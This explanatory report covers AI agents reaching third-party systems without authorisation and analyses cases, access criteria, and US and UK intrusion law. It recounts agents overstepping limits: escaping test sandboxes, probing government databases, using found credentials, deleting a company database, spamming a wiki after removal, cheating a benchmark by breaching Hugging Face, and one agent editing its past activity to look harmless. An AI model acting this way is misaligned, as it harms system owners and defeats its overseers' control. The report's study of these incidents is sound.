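# Unauthorised access and trace removal by AI agents on third-party systems

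## How AI agents come to act on other people's systems

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line or online accounts. Since late 2025, agents have entered several third-party systems, meaning computer systems owned by someone other than the agent's developer, operator or user. Criminals and spies directed some of these intrusions. Others began as a laboratory test or an office task, and the agent went further than anyone had asked. At least one agent later edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq about an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

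Authorisation here means permission from the system's owner, so an agent may be technically able to enter a system without being authorised to. Ordinary chatbots rarely raised this problem because they only produced text, whereas agents can use websites, run code and change the systems they connect to. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* draws this contrast for general readers. According to a document from a June hearing of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the move from typing prompts to deploying agents was the most critical structural change of the past year, and attackers were making it along with businesses.

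### From text to action

A language model cannot open a web page by itself. A surrounding program, usually called the harness, does that. Suppose a user asks an agent for a state's vote totals by county. The harness sends the model a block of text containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a web address to open. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next call. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

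When a system refuses an agent's request, the model receives the refusal as more text. If the state's website returns an error or asks for a fee, the model may next tell the user that the figures cost money, or it may try to get them some other way. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributed most of the behaviour in an October 2026 incident report to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. The loop can also run for a long time without human involvement. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, describes an attack in which a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 of them at once.

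Perplexity, an AI search company, told the US government in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that desktop platforms such as Windows and macOS treat application code as trusted. Someone can test an application before installing it. An AI agent's commands, however, do not exist until the model writes them, so any check on a particular command has to happen while the agent runs.

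To get into most private systems, an agent needs a credential such as a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that a system issues to a person or program and accepts as proof of identity). Anyone who holds a valid credential can get in. Credentials are also sent further than people expect, because the harness passes what it reads to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from the security firm NordLayer. An engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file with the one token it needed. The same file held production passwords and a token for the human resources system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

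Operators often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent and its code can reach. A sandbox gives other people's systems little protection unless it has outbound controls, which are rules that limit the outside addresses a system may contact. Without them, code that cannot touch the rest of its own machine may still be able to connect to someone else's. Instructions to the agent are no substitute for these controls. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions in July 2026, and according to its later assessment, Claude's instructions in the test runs behind them described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. System owners also use outbound controls. Perplexity's checks on the addresses its own servers may contact helped block the attack that Markovic describes.

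A log is a time-stamped record of what happened on a system. An entry in a web server's log typically gives the time, the visitor's network address, the page or file involved and the outcome. For agents there is also a transcript, which records the instructions, the model's output, every tool call and every result in the loop. A web server's log can show that a request arrived, but a transcript is needed to show what task the request was part of.

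### Who holds which record

Up to five parties are involved when an agent accesses a third-party system. The developer trains the model. The operator runs the agent and sets its task, and the user gives it requests. The system owner is the organisation whose system the agent reaches. Intermediary services carry requests between the agent and that system. They include cloud platforms, proxy servers (which forward traffic under their own addresses), code-hosting sites and software package libraries. One organisation often fills several of these roles. Anthropic is both developer and operator when it tests Claude, and a criminal who runs an agent on a commercial model is both operator and user. Tests may also involve another firm. Irregular, an independent testing company, worked on the evaluations behind incidents that Google, Meta and Anthropic each disclosed, as Tom's Guide notes.

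Developers can keep the text that passes through their models for as long as their contracts and retention rules allow, and they can keep full transcripts of their own tests. These are the most detailed records, but someone has to read them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) resulted from such a review, which covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The earliest of the three intrusions happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and had identified all three by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

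An operator can keep the agent's instructions and settings, a list of the credentials the operator issued, any human approvals and a log of tool calls. Many of these records exist only if the operator decided beforehand to keep them. The records a user holds depend on the product. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) examined Perplexity's browser agent and found browser profiles, cookies and browsing data on the user's machine, while Perplexity's servers hosted the chat and agent sessions.

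The system owner sees little beyond the incoming requests. An agent working through a user's logged-in browser inherits that user's privileges, which obscures both the agent's identity and the limits of its task. The vendor Token makes this point in The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026). Token has a commercial interest in the problem, but its claim follows from how credentials work. Intermediaries' logs can supply some of the missing information. In the attack on Perplexity, Amazon's audit logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups of files in Perplexity's cloud storage over 14 hours, in addition to the activity recorded in Perplexity's own application logs.

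On 18 July 2026, a Claude model working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, leaving the name and contact fields blank. The submission was flagged as spam. Anthropic had the transcript and could have identified the sender, but Search Engine Journal reports that the company did not discover the submission until 28 September, ten weeks later.

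The evidence is scattered among several parties, which the commentary on Mondaq treats as a legal problem because those parties have divergent interests in how a court or regulator interprets it. Even a careful observer sees only its own part of the evidence. Amazon caught attack agents on decoy systems in October and November 2026 but could not verify what those agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, both companies published detailed accounts, which the internet security company Akamai called uncharacteristic of the industry.

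### Three routes to a third-party system

The most ordinary way for AI agents to come to act on other people's systems is while carrying out a user's task, without anyone intending it. An Anthropic employee was using Claude for a statistics project that drew on public data when the model, without being asked, requested a token that let it query a Georgia state government dashboard of vote counts normally available for a fee. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* reports that Anthropic confirmed this on 25 October 2026 and said Claude had not entered the voter registration system. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that, according to Georgia's secretary of state's office, the information was available free of charge on its public Data Hub.

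Agents can also reach other people's systems during tests and training runs. Developers give agents security exercises, often with the usual safeguards off, to measure what the models can do. Tom's Guide reports that in May 2026 a Gemini model that Google had meant to keep offline got online through a configuration problem, then used public information and guessed credentials to enter three companies' systems. In the test that Mondaq's commentary discusses, AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and the agent went on to message real people. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations whose sites or services its models might have affected, as part of a wider review of the models' behaviour. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026), published that month, describes an agent reaching non-public files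 on a government statistics portal, with no sign of patient records. Because the agent was OpenAI's, a test or training run is the more likely explanation, but a user's request could also have led it to the files.

An attacker can also use an agent to attack a victim directly. Whoever attacked Perplexity in the autumn of 2026 wanted credentials for the AI models that Amazon sells through its Bedrock service. The agent probed Perplexity for two weeks, sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes at its peak, and got nothing. Files the attacker had left exposed on its own server showed that the agent had also targeted other firms and stolen secrets from two of them. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) discusses a similar operation from a year earlier, a state-run campaign that used Claude against targets around the world until Anthropic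 disrupted it.

The FBI warned in November 2026 about ARTEX, a free framework that lets people with minimal technical expertise run intrusions using a language model of their choice (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists known victims. The person directing the agent may also claim a legitimate purpose. The start-up Cathedral sent agents into Anthropic's business systems and reported the results through Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic accused it of breaking the scheme's rules, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

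### Cases since November 2025

Any list of cases is incomplete. The security company Manifold counts 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. This count excludes deliberate attacks. The median time from an incident's first action to its disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. At that pace, many unintended intrusions from October and November 2026 will not yet be public, so the prominence of attackers among the latest cases is weak evidence that test runs have become safer.

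| Date | Whose agent | Whose system | Route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (reported) | State-run group using Claude | Multiple organisations worldwide | Attacker | CrowdStrike |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Three organisations | Test run | Mexico Business News |
| May 2026 | Google | Three companies | Test run | Tom's Guide |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Test run | Tom's Guide |
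| July 2026 | Anthropic | Philadelphia Police Department | Test run | Search Engine Journal |
| August 2026 (reported) | Meta | Unnamed company | Test run | Tom's Guide |
| August 2026 (reported) | AISI | GitHub and its users | Test run | Mondaq |
| September 2026 (reported) | OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Probably test or training run | The Hacker News |
| October 2026 (reported) | Anthropic | State of Georgia | User | Tech Times UK |
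| October 2026 (reported) | Cathedral | Anthropic | Attacker (bug-bounty claim) | TechRadar |
| October 2026 | Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | ConnectWise and its customers | Attacker | iAfrica |
| November 2026 (reported) | Chinese-speaking attacker | Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks | Attacker | iAfrica |
| November 2026 (reported) | South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | Attacker | iAfrica |
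| October–November 2026 | Unidentified attacker | Perplexity (blocked) and two unnamed companies | Attacker | Markovic |

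## What counts as unauthorised access

Some of the incidents listed above were plainly break-ins. Others, such as Claude's use of the Georgia vote dashboard, are harder to classify. Deciding whether an agent intruded requires knowing what it reached, whether the owner permitted that access, and what the operator had told the agent to do.

Access means entering a computer system or a particular part of it, such as a folder or a database. The US Supreme Court defined the word this way in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same definition in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), a case about shopping agents. Every visitor to a public website enters the part its owner has opened to everyone. An agent that sends a trick request to try to reach private records, and gets only an error message, has attempted to access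 them and failed.

The system's owner grants authorisation and the agent's operator sets its scope, so an agent can have one without the other. A criminal's agent, for example, usually stays within its scope throughout an intrusion, because its operator wants it inside the victim's network.

A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, in April 2026, according to its founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working on a routine problem in a test environment when it hit a credential error. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but its hosting provider, Railway, also accepted it for deletions. No outsider had told the agent to keep out, but PocketOS had not asked it to delete anything.

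### What agents tried and where they got in

The best public evidence on agents that went beyond ordinary use of a website comes from outside investigators who studied traffic linked to OpenAI. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, analyses about 30,000 scans that agents may have made on urlquery.net. This web-security service opens links for its users and publishes a report on each one. Most of the agents appeared to be looking up facts to answer research questions. On three occasions in May and June 2026, agents began probing the data provider for weaknesses when ordinary requests failed.

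The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports seven probes at the library, where the agents were trying to get a photograph, and twelve at Data USA. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of the probes worked, but said that their records were incomplete and that successful attempts could have gone through private scans or other services. They tied the Data USA and AIHW attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, and were less sure about the New Mexico ones.

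A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more failed attempts, this time using records from a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a civil-rights statistics site run by the US Department of Education. At least one was a crude attempt to make the database treat input as a command and return more than it should. The traffic closely matched a question in a Google benchmark for web research, which doesn't call for hacking. It asks which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial harassment. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI but doesn't prove its involvement, because senders choose their own tags.

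The other attempt was at Library and Archives Canada, where the agents seemed to be looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of 899 requests carried attack code. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute these to OpenAI. The Department of Education told reporters it had found no impact on its website or databases, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* reports a similar assurance from Canada's cyber security centre.

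Agents got into some pre-production servers, where organisations test changes before release. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public records for the digital-forensics start-up Asymmetric Security. They found that agents had reached pre-production systems including AIHW's. Some of the requests returned data, all of it public as far as the team knew. Most of the other suspicious activity they describe consisted of attempts. For example, agents looked for exposed configuration files on a climate-data site, but the team saw no evidence that they found any. The team also confirmed the database probe at the Department of Education but could not verify that it had extracted anything. Because some records had been erased or were inaccessible, the team could not rule out access to sensitive data.

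Both investigations apparently include the AIHW visit but label it differently. In Mint's account of the Transluce findings, anti-bot measures stopped the agents on AIHW's main site, so they moved to the pre-production server and downloaded a public file there. Transluce lists the episode as a failed hack because the exploits did not work, while Asymmetric lists entry to the server as a success. Both labels fit, but a reader who sees only the headlines could easily count one event as two.

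*OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports Asymmetric's count of 55 websites from which agents took data, and notes that no outside expert had confirmed the findings. Most of that data was public, so the figure counts sites visited and is a poor measure of how many owners suffered an intrusion. The investigators saw only the traffic that agents had sent through a few services with open records. Neither Transluce report found an agent reaching non-public data, but an agent did so in June at Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The absence of such cases from these records is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

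### Three criteria and six hard cases

People who judge whether an AI agent's access was unauthorised tend to rely on one of three criteria. They ask whether the agent got past a technical barrier, whether the system owner's terms forbade what it did, or whether its operator's instructions forbade it. When applied to six cases, the criteria gave conflicting results in nearly all of them.

| Case | Passed a technical barrier? | Owner's terms forbade it? | Operator's instructions forbade it? |
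|---|---|---|---|
| Working key found in a public repository | Yes, with a valid key | Usually | Often silent |
| Open pre-production server holding public data | No | Often silent | Often silent |
| Database probe of a public data service, no proven result | No | Usually | Often silent |
| Notes on an openly editable wiki | No | Not at first | Yes |
| PocketOS's database, deleted with a valid token | No | No | Yes |
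| Shopping agent using its customer's login | Disputed | Yes | No |

Programmers sometimes leave working keys in public code by mistake, and an agent that finds one can use it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, relaying the New York Times, reports a similar case at the US Census Bureau, where an agent used login credentials it had found online to get publicly available data. The agent did not bypass the login, but whoever issued the credentials issued them to somebody else, and an agent that finds credentials this way has no reason to think otherwise. It is proper, however, to use a key that the owner published on purpose, such as the shared demonstration keys that some data providers hand out, mainly to count and limit requests. OpenAI said that none of its agents' visits to US agencies amounted to a breach. That is a fair description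 of the harm, which was slight, but it does not settle whether the agent had permission to use those credentials.

Accessing a pre-production server with no login is easier to excuse. An owner who leaves a machine open to the internet has given visitors no sign to stay out, and someone who stumbles on it and copies a public file has done little wrong. But AIHW's main site had just turned the agents away as bots when they went to a second server for the same material. A human researcher would have understood that the institute did not want automated collection, so the visit looks unauthorised even though nothing on the second server blocked it. The counterargument is that AIHW publishes the file for everyone, so it can only have objected to the method.

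The barrier criterion misclassifies the database probe if only the result counts. The Department of Education opened its data service for ordinary questions about schools. A query designed to get more than the service offers falls outside that permission, whether or not it works, so "attempted unauthorised access" is the accurate label. Intent can be hard to infer from such requests. In the 40 seconds before the probe, the agents sent a run of odd inputs, and Cable and colleagues could not tell what they were for without seeing the agents' own records. None of the three criteria covers the volume of requests, though a site that permits each request may still struggle to handle 200,000 of them.

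DSEWiki is a German-language programming wiki that visitors can edit. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), OpenAI's agents were doing timed web-research tasks in an environment intended to let them read the internet but not write to it. They discovered that they could post to the wiki and used it as a message board, so they were outside their scope from the first post. Whether they lacked the owner's permission is less clear, because an open wiki invites strangers to write, although a message board for someone else's test agents is far from the wiki's purpose. Any doubt should have ended when the administrator began deleting their pages, but the agents kept posting.

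*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents also posting messages and sharing data on sites other than the wiki. The Express Tribune (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI had found 18 such sites. According to the same report, the behaviour did not amount to hacking and was in some respects closer to spam. That seems right, because spam can be unauthorised without being a break-in, and treating the two as the same makes the serious cases harder to identify.

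PocketOS's agent had a credential that the host accepted, but its own operator had not permitted what it did. The shopping agent is the opposite case, because it does exactly what its customer asks on a site whose owner has forbidden it.

Of the three criteria, only a barrier is strong evidence that the owner has refused permission. Written terms are weaker evidence, because few people read them and owners write them broadly. The operator's instructions are not evidence of the owner's wishes. Breaking them is a separate failing, which a company may want to know about even when no third party has a complaint. If terms count at all, a website could make any visitor an intruder by adding a line of small print. That is a good reason not to attach criminal penalties to breaches of terms of service, but an owner can still use terms to withhold permission.

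### Does an accepted credential amount to permission?

Anyone defending an agent that entered with a valid key can say that the system let it in. Spelled out, the defence runs like this:

1. Only the owner can authorise access to a system.
2. The owner decides who may enter by setting the rules that the system applies at login.
3. Those rules admit anyone who presents a valid credential.
4. So the owner has authorised anyone who presents a valid credential.

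The argument for basing the law on what a system actually enforces has some merit. Login rules are the only part of an owner's wishes that a program can check, and people should not be prosecuted for misjudging wishes that nobody wrote down. Such a law would also let everyone know in advance which access is unauthorised.

The argument first goes wrong in premise 2, which treats the login check as the owner's decision rather than a way of carrying it out. A bank decides to let customers into their own accounts, and it asks for a password because it cannot see who is typing. A thief with a customer's password passes the check but is still not that customer. If the argument worked, nobody could commit an intrusion with a stolen password, yet stolen passwords are among the most common means of intrusion.

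An account holder's consent may not always be enough to make access authorised. A definition based on consent would exclude stolen credentials and still cover the shopping agent, whose customer logged in willingly. Eric Tung, one of the judges who heard the Amazon case, described the situation as a user giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a court report on Stockopedia. But in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former employee whose associates had entered his old firm's database with a password that a current employee had willingly shared. The dissenting judge feared that the reasoning could apply to ordinary people who share passwords with their families. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided the same year, the court held that a site may revoke a company's access even if users have given the company their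 logins, as Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains.

The PocketOS case exposes a weakness in premise 3. Railway's system accepted a domain-management token for deleting PocketOS's data, although nobody at PocketOS had meant the token to be used that way. Systems often permit more than anyone decided to allow, because broad credentials are easier to issue than narrow ones.

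A credential that a system accepts is good evidence of permission for someone who received it in the ordinary way and has no reason to doubt that they may use it. An agent that finds a key in a stranger's files, or in an unrelated file belonging to its operator, has reason to doubt that it has permission to use the key.

### The law in the United States

The main US statute on computer intrusion is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its most widely used provision applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and thereby obtains information. Attempts are crimes too. A company that sues under this provision must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

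*Van Buren* narrowed the second branch, "exceeds authorized access". Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database only for police work, but the Supreme Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a violation. The test is whether a given file or database is open or closed to the person, which the Court compared to a gate that is either up or down. The Court left open, and has not since settled, whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a contract or policy can too. For agents, this is the dispute between the first two criteria.

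In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the analytics company hiQ had collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data probably does not count as access "without authorization", but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. On this approach, an agent that reads public pages in breach of a website's terms risks a contract claim but probably does not violate the CFAA. An agent that logs in with a found key is in a much worse position, because a login is the kind of barrier the courts look for.

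*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that uses a customer's login. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an assistant that can shop. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that the assistant did not have permission to use its store. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it. The parties dispute whether Perplexity altered the identifying information after Amazon blocked the assistant once. In March 2026 a district judge, relying on *Power Ventures*, ordered Perplexity to stop. The order never took effect because Perplexity's appeal led to a stay.

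In August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside without deciding whether Amazon had authorised anything. It held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers at all. When the assistant shops, it takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was therefore the one accessing Amazon's systems. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* concludes that telling Perplexity to stay away was not enough, because Amazon first had to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers.

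The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), and it depends heavily on how Comet works. If an agent's browser ran on the provider's servers, the agent would contact the shop directly, and the same reasoning might lead to the opposite result. The court also left site owners free to enforce their terms through contract and tort claims, as Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026) notes.

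Amazon has since pursued that route. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's further attempt to block Perplexity. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that data from its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports Amazon's objections that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords.

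Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge narrowed the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Treating these devices separately would make sense if the assistant works differently on them, because the appeal depended on which computers exchange data with each other. No court has yet decided after a trial whether a site's owner can block an agent sent by a customer.

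### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the intended access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The computer that performs the function can be the person's own, and the person need not actually gain access. A probe that returns an error can therefore be a complete offence, whereas a US prosecutor would have to charge it as an attempt.

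The courts have applied the Act to minor cases. In 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted and fined Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, for testing a tsunami charity's donation site for a weakness. He said he had given the site money and then feared it was a fraud. The test found nothing and did no damage. A person who knowingly sent a British site the queries that agents sent to the Department of Education would be in much the same position.

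The Act also defines authorisation, which the CFAA does not. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and lacks consent from someone who is. The House of Lords relied on that phrase in a 1999 case about an American Express employee who could open customer accounts for her work but had looked at some that were not assigned to her. Being able to open one account did not authorise her to open the rest. This comes close to rejecting the credential argument outright, because her login worked for every account. The ruling also fits the PocketOS token better than *Van Buren* does, because it depends on what someone consented to, not on what the credential can reach. However, PocketOS was acting on its own data, and a prosecution over its agent's mistake would be unlikely.

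The Act's knowledge requirement narrows its scope considerably. An operator who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find has the necessary intent, because the Act does not require intent to access any particular computer. An operator who asks for prescription statistics does not have that intent if the agent breaks into a system to get them, at least the first time it happens.

### Whose intent counts when nobody ordered the act

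At the June hearing, John Hinderaker, a judge on the Ninth Circuit panel, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Perplexity argued that its assistant has no intent beyond what the user directs, so any intent belongs to the user. Amazon replied that the conduct is Perplexity's because the assistant acts autonomously and Perplexity's servers direct it. The panel concluded that a tool cannot "access" anything in the statutory sense, which attributed the act to the customer but did not settle attribution in general. The law firm Shumaker points out that when a statute depends on what a person knows or intends, courts may have to decide whose knowledge or intent counts for an agent's act.

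Attributing the access to the customer works poorly for most of the incidents in this field. Someone who asks Comet for a phone charger does want it to use Amazon, but someone who asks an agent for school statistics has not asked it to probe a database and would probably be appalled to learn that it had. In a test run there may be no customer, only a company that is developer, operator and user at once. Attributing the access to the user then means attributing it to the company, which intended the research task but not the probe.

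One way to fill the gap is to treat the agent's apparent aims as the operator's, much as civil law holds employers liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. The comparison is attractive because the operator profits from the agent and can control it. But an employee can form their own intentions, and the law can punish the employee as well. With an agent, a court would have to attribute to the company a purpose that no human held, and criminal courts have generally been reluctant to do that without a clear statute. Civil claims are less demanding. Negligence depends on whether the operator took reasonable care, so a site owner with real losses may not need to prove intent.

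A second approach considers what the people in charge knew. The first time an agent responds to a failed search by attacking the website, the operator can honestly say that nobody foresaw it. After several incidents, that is harder to believe, and an operator who keeps running the same agents under the same conditions starts to look reckless, or worse. Similarly, in *Power Ventures*, the company was liable for carrying on after Facebook had told it to stop. But I don't think the case shows that a warning from one site owner puts an operator on notice about all the others.

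Neither answer affects whether the access was authorised. That depends on whether the owner of the wiki or statistics server gave permission, whatever the operator's staff intended, and an unintended intrusion takes the owner as much work to investigate as a deliberate one. Intent does affect blame and punishment, and the dates may matter most for those questions. OpenAI learned of the Medicare intrusion in mid-August, according to Smalley. Cable and colleagues recorded similar agent traffic as late as 16 September, although they did not firmly tie this traffic to OpenAI.

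## How agents get into external platforms

An agent without the owner's permission needs at least one weakness to get in, and usually several. These form an access path, in which each weakness gives the agent what it needs to use the next. In the PocketOS case there were two weaknesses. An unrelated file contained a token, and the host accepted that token for deletions. If either had been absent, the database would not have been deleted.

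A defender can therefore block a path into a system by removing a single link, but an intruder who knows another path is only delayed. Fixing a bug usually closes one path, while removing the permissions that any bug would have exposed can close many. This difference mattered a great deal in the Hugging Face intrusion, the best-documented intrusion by agents so far.

### Six classes of weakness

The simplest weakness is a credential left where strangers can read it, as in the Census Bureau case. It works until it expires or someone cancels it, and an agent can read a lot of public text quickly and try each credential it finds. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face user tokens on the open internet on a single day in May 2026 and used them to create a repository, a shared store for code or data.

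Anyone who finds the address of a service that needs no password can access it. Public web pages are meant to work this way, and the agents that accessed AIHW's open pre-production server obtained only a public file. The risk is greater when an open service acts on a visitor's behalf, such as by running code the visitor submits.

Many platforms accept files from strangers and run a program to check, convert or preview each one. Some file formats can refer to other files, and some contain text that the program treats as an instruction. If the program doesn't refuse to follow these references or instructions, the uploader can influence what a machine inside the owner's network does. The probe at the US Department of Education tried to exploit a similar confusion between data and commands. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells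 security monitoring, recommends treating downloaded models and datasets as untrusted code.

An account with too much privilege does not let an intruder in by itself, but it increases what the intruder can reach afterwards. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job needs. Organisations drift away from this because a missing permission stops somebody's work the same day, while a surplus one causes no trouble until an intruder uses it. Accounts that belong to programs are especially likely to have excess access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written before the full reports on Hugging Face came out, attributed most of what the intruder achieved after it could run code to exposed service credentials.

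Connected systems also trust one another. A company's private network may trust every machine on it. In another common arrangement, one system checks who a user is and issues a signed token stating the user's identity, and the other systems check only the signature. Anyone who steals the signing key can then forge tokens for any user. This trust allows lateral movement, which means using access to one machine or account to reach others.

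Finally, an intruder can deceive people into granting access. Human attackers often do this, but it plays little part in the best-documented agent cases. The nearest example comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI studying its agents' transcripts. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 10 July agents requested access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face, and a few of these requests succeeded. Requesting access is not in itself deceptive, but an owner who took the applicant for a human researcher would have misunderstood who was getting access.

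### From a security test to Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards off. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that people share, to try to cheat on the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale.

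The companies' first statements seemed to disagree because each described a different part of the same attack chain, as later reports showed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI cited stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is the detailed account from the victim's side. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary covers about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, dated between 9 and 13 July. They span about four and a half days, of which the agents spent roughly two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems.

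| Date in July | What the agents gained | Class of weakness | Control that would have broken this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | A way out to the internet | Unknown software flaw; trust between connected systems | Outbound controls on the shared package server |
| 9 | A machine to work from | Service open without a password | A login, and outbound controls on the machine |
| 9 | Storage under someone else's name | Exposed credential | Expiry or cancellation of the leaked key |
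| 10 | Uploads as existing Hugging Face users | Exposed credentials | Automatic cancellation of keys found in public data |
| 11 | Code running on production workers | Flaws in processing outsiders' files | Isolated workers that hold no valuable credentials |
| 11–12 | Administrative access across several clusters | Excess privilege | Least privilege for the workers' accounts |
| 12–13 | Internal network and private code | Trust between connected systems | A private network that admits only approved machines |

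### Out of the test environment

OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct internet connection. They got software packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched the packages from public sources and kept copies. Every sandbox could connect to this server, so an agent that could make it fetch something other than a package could use it to reach the internet.

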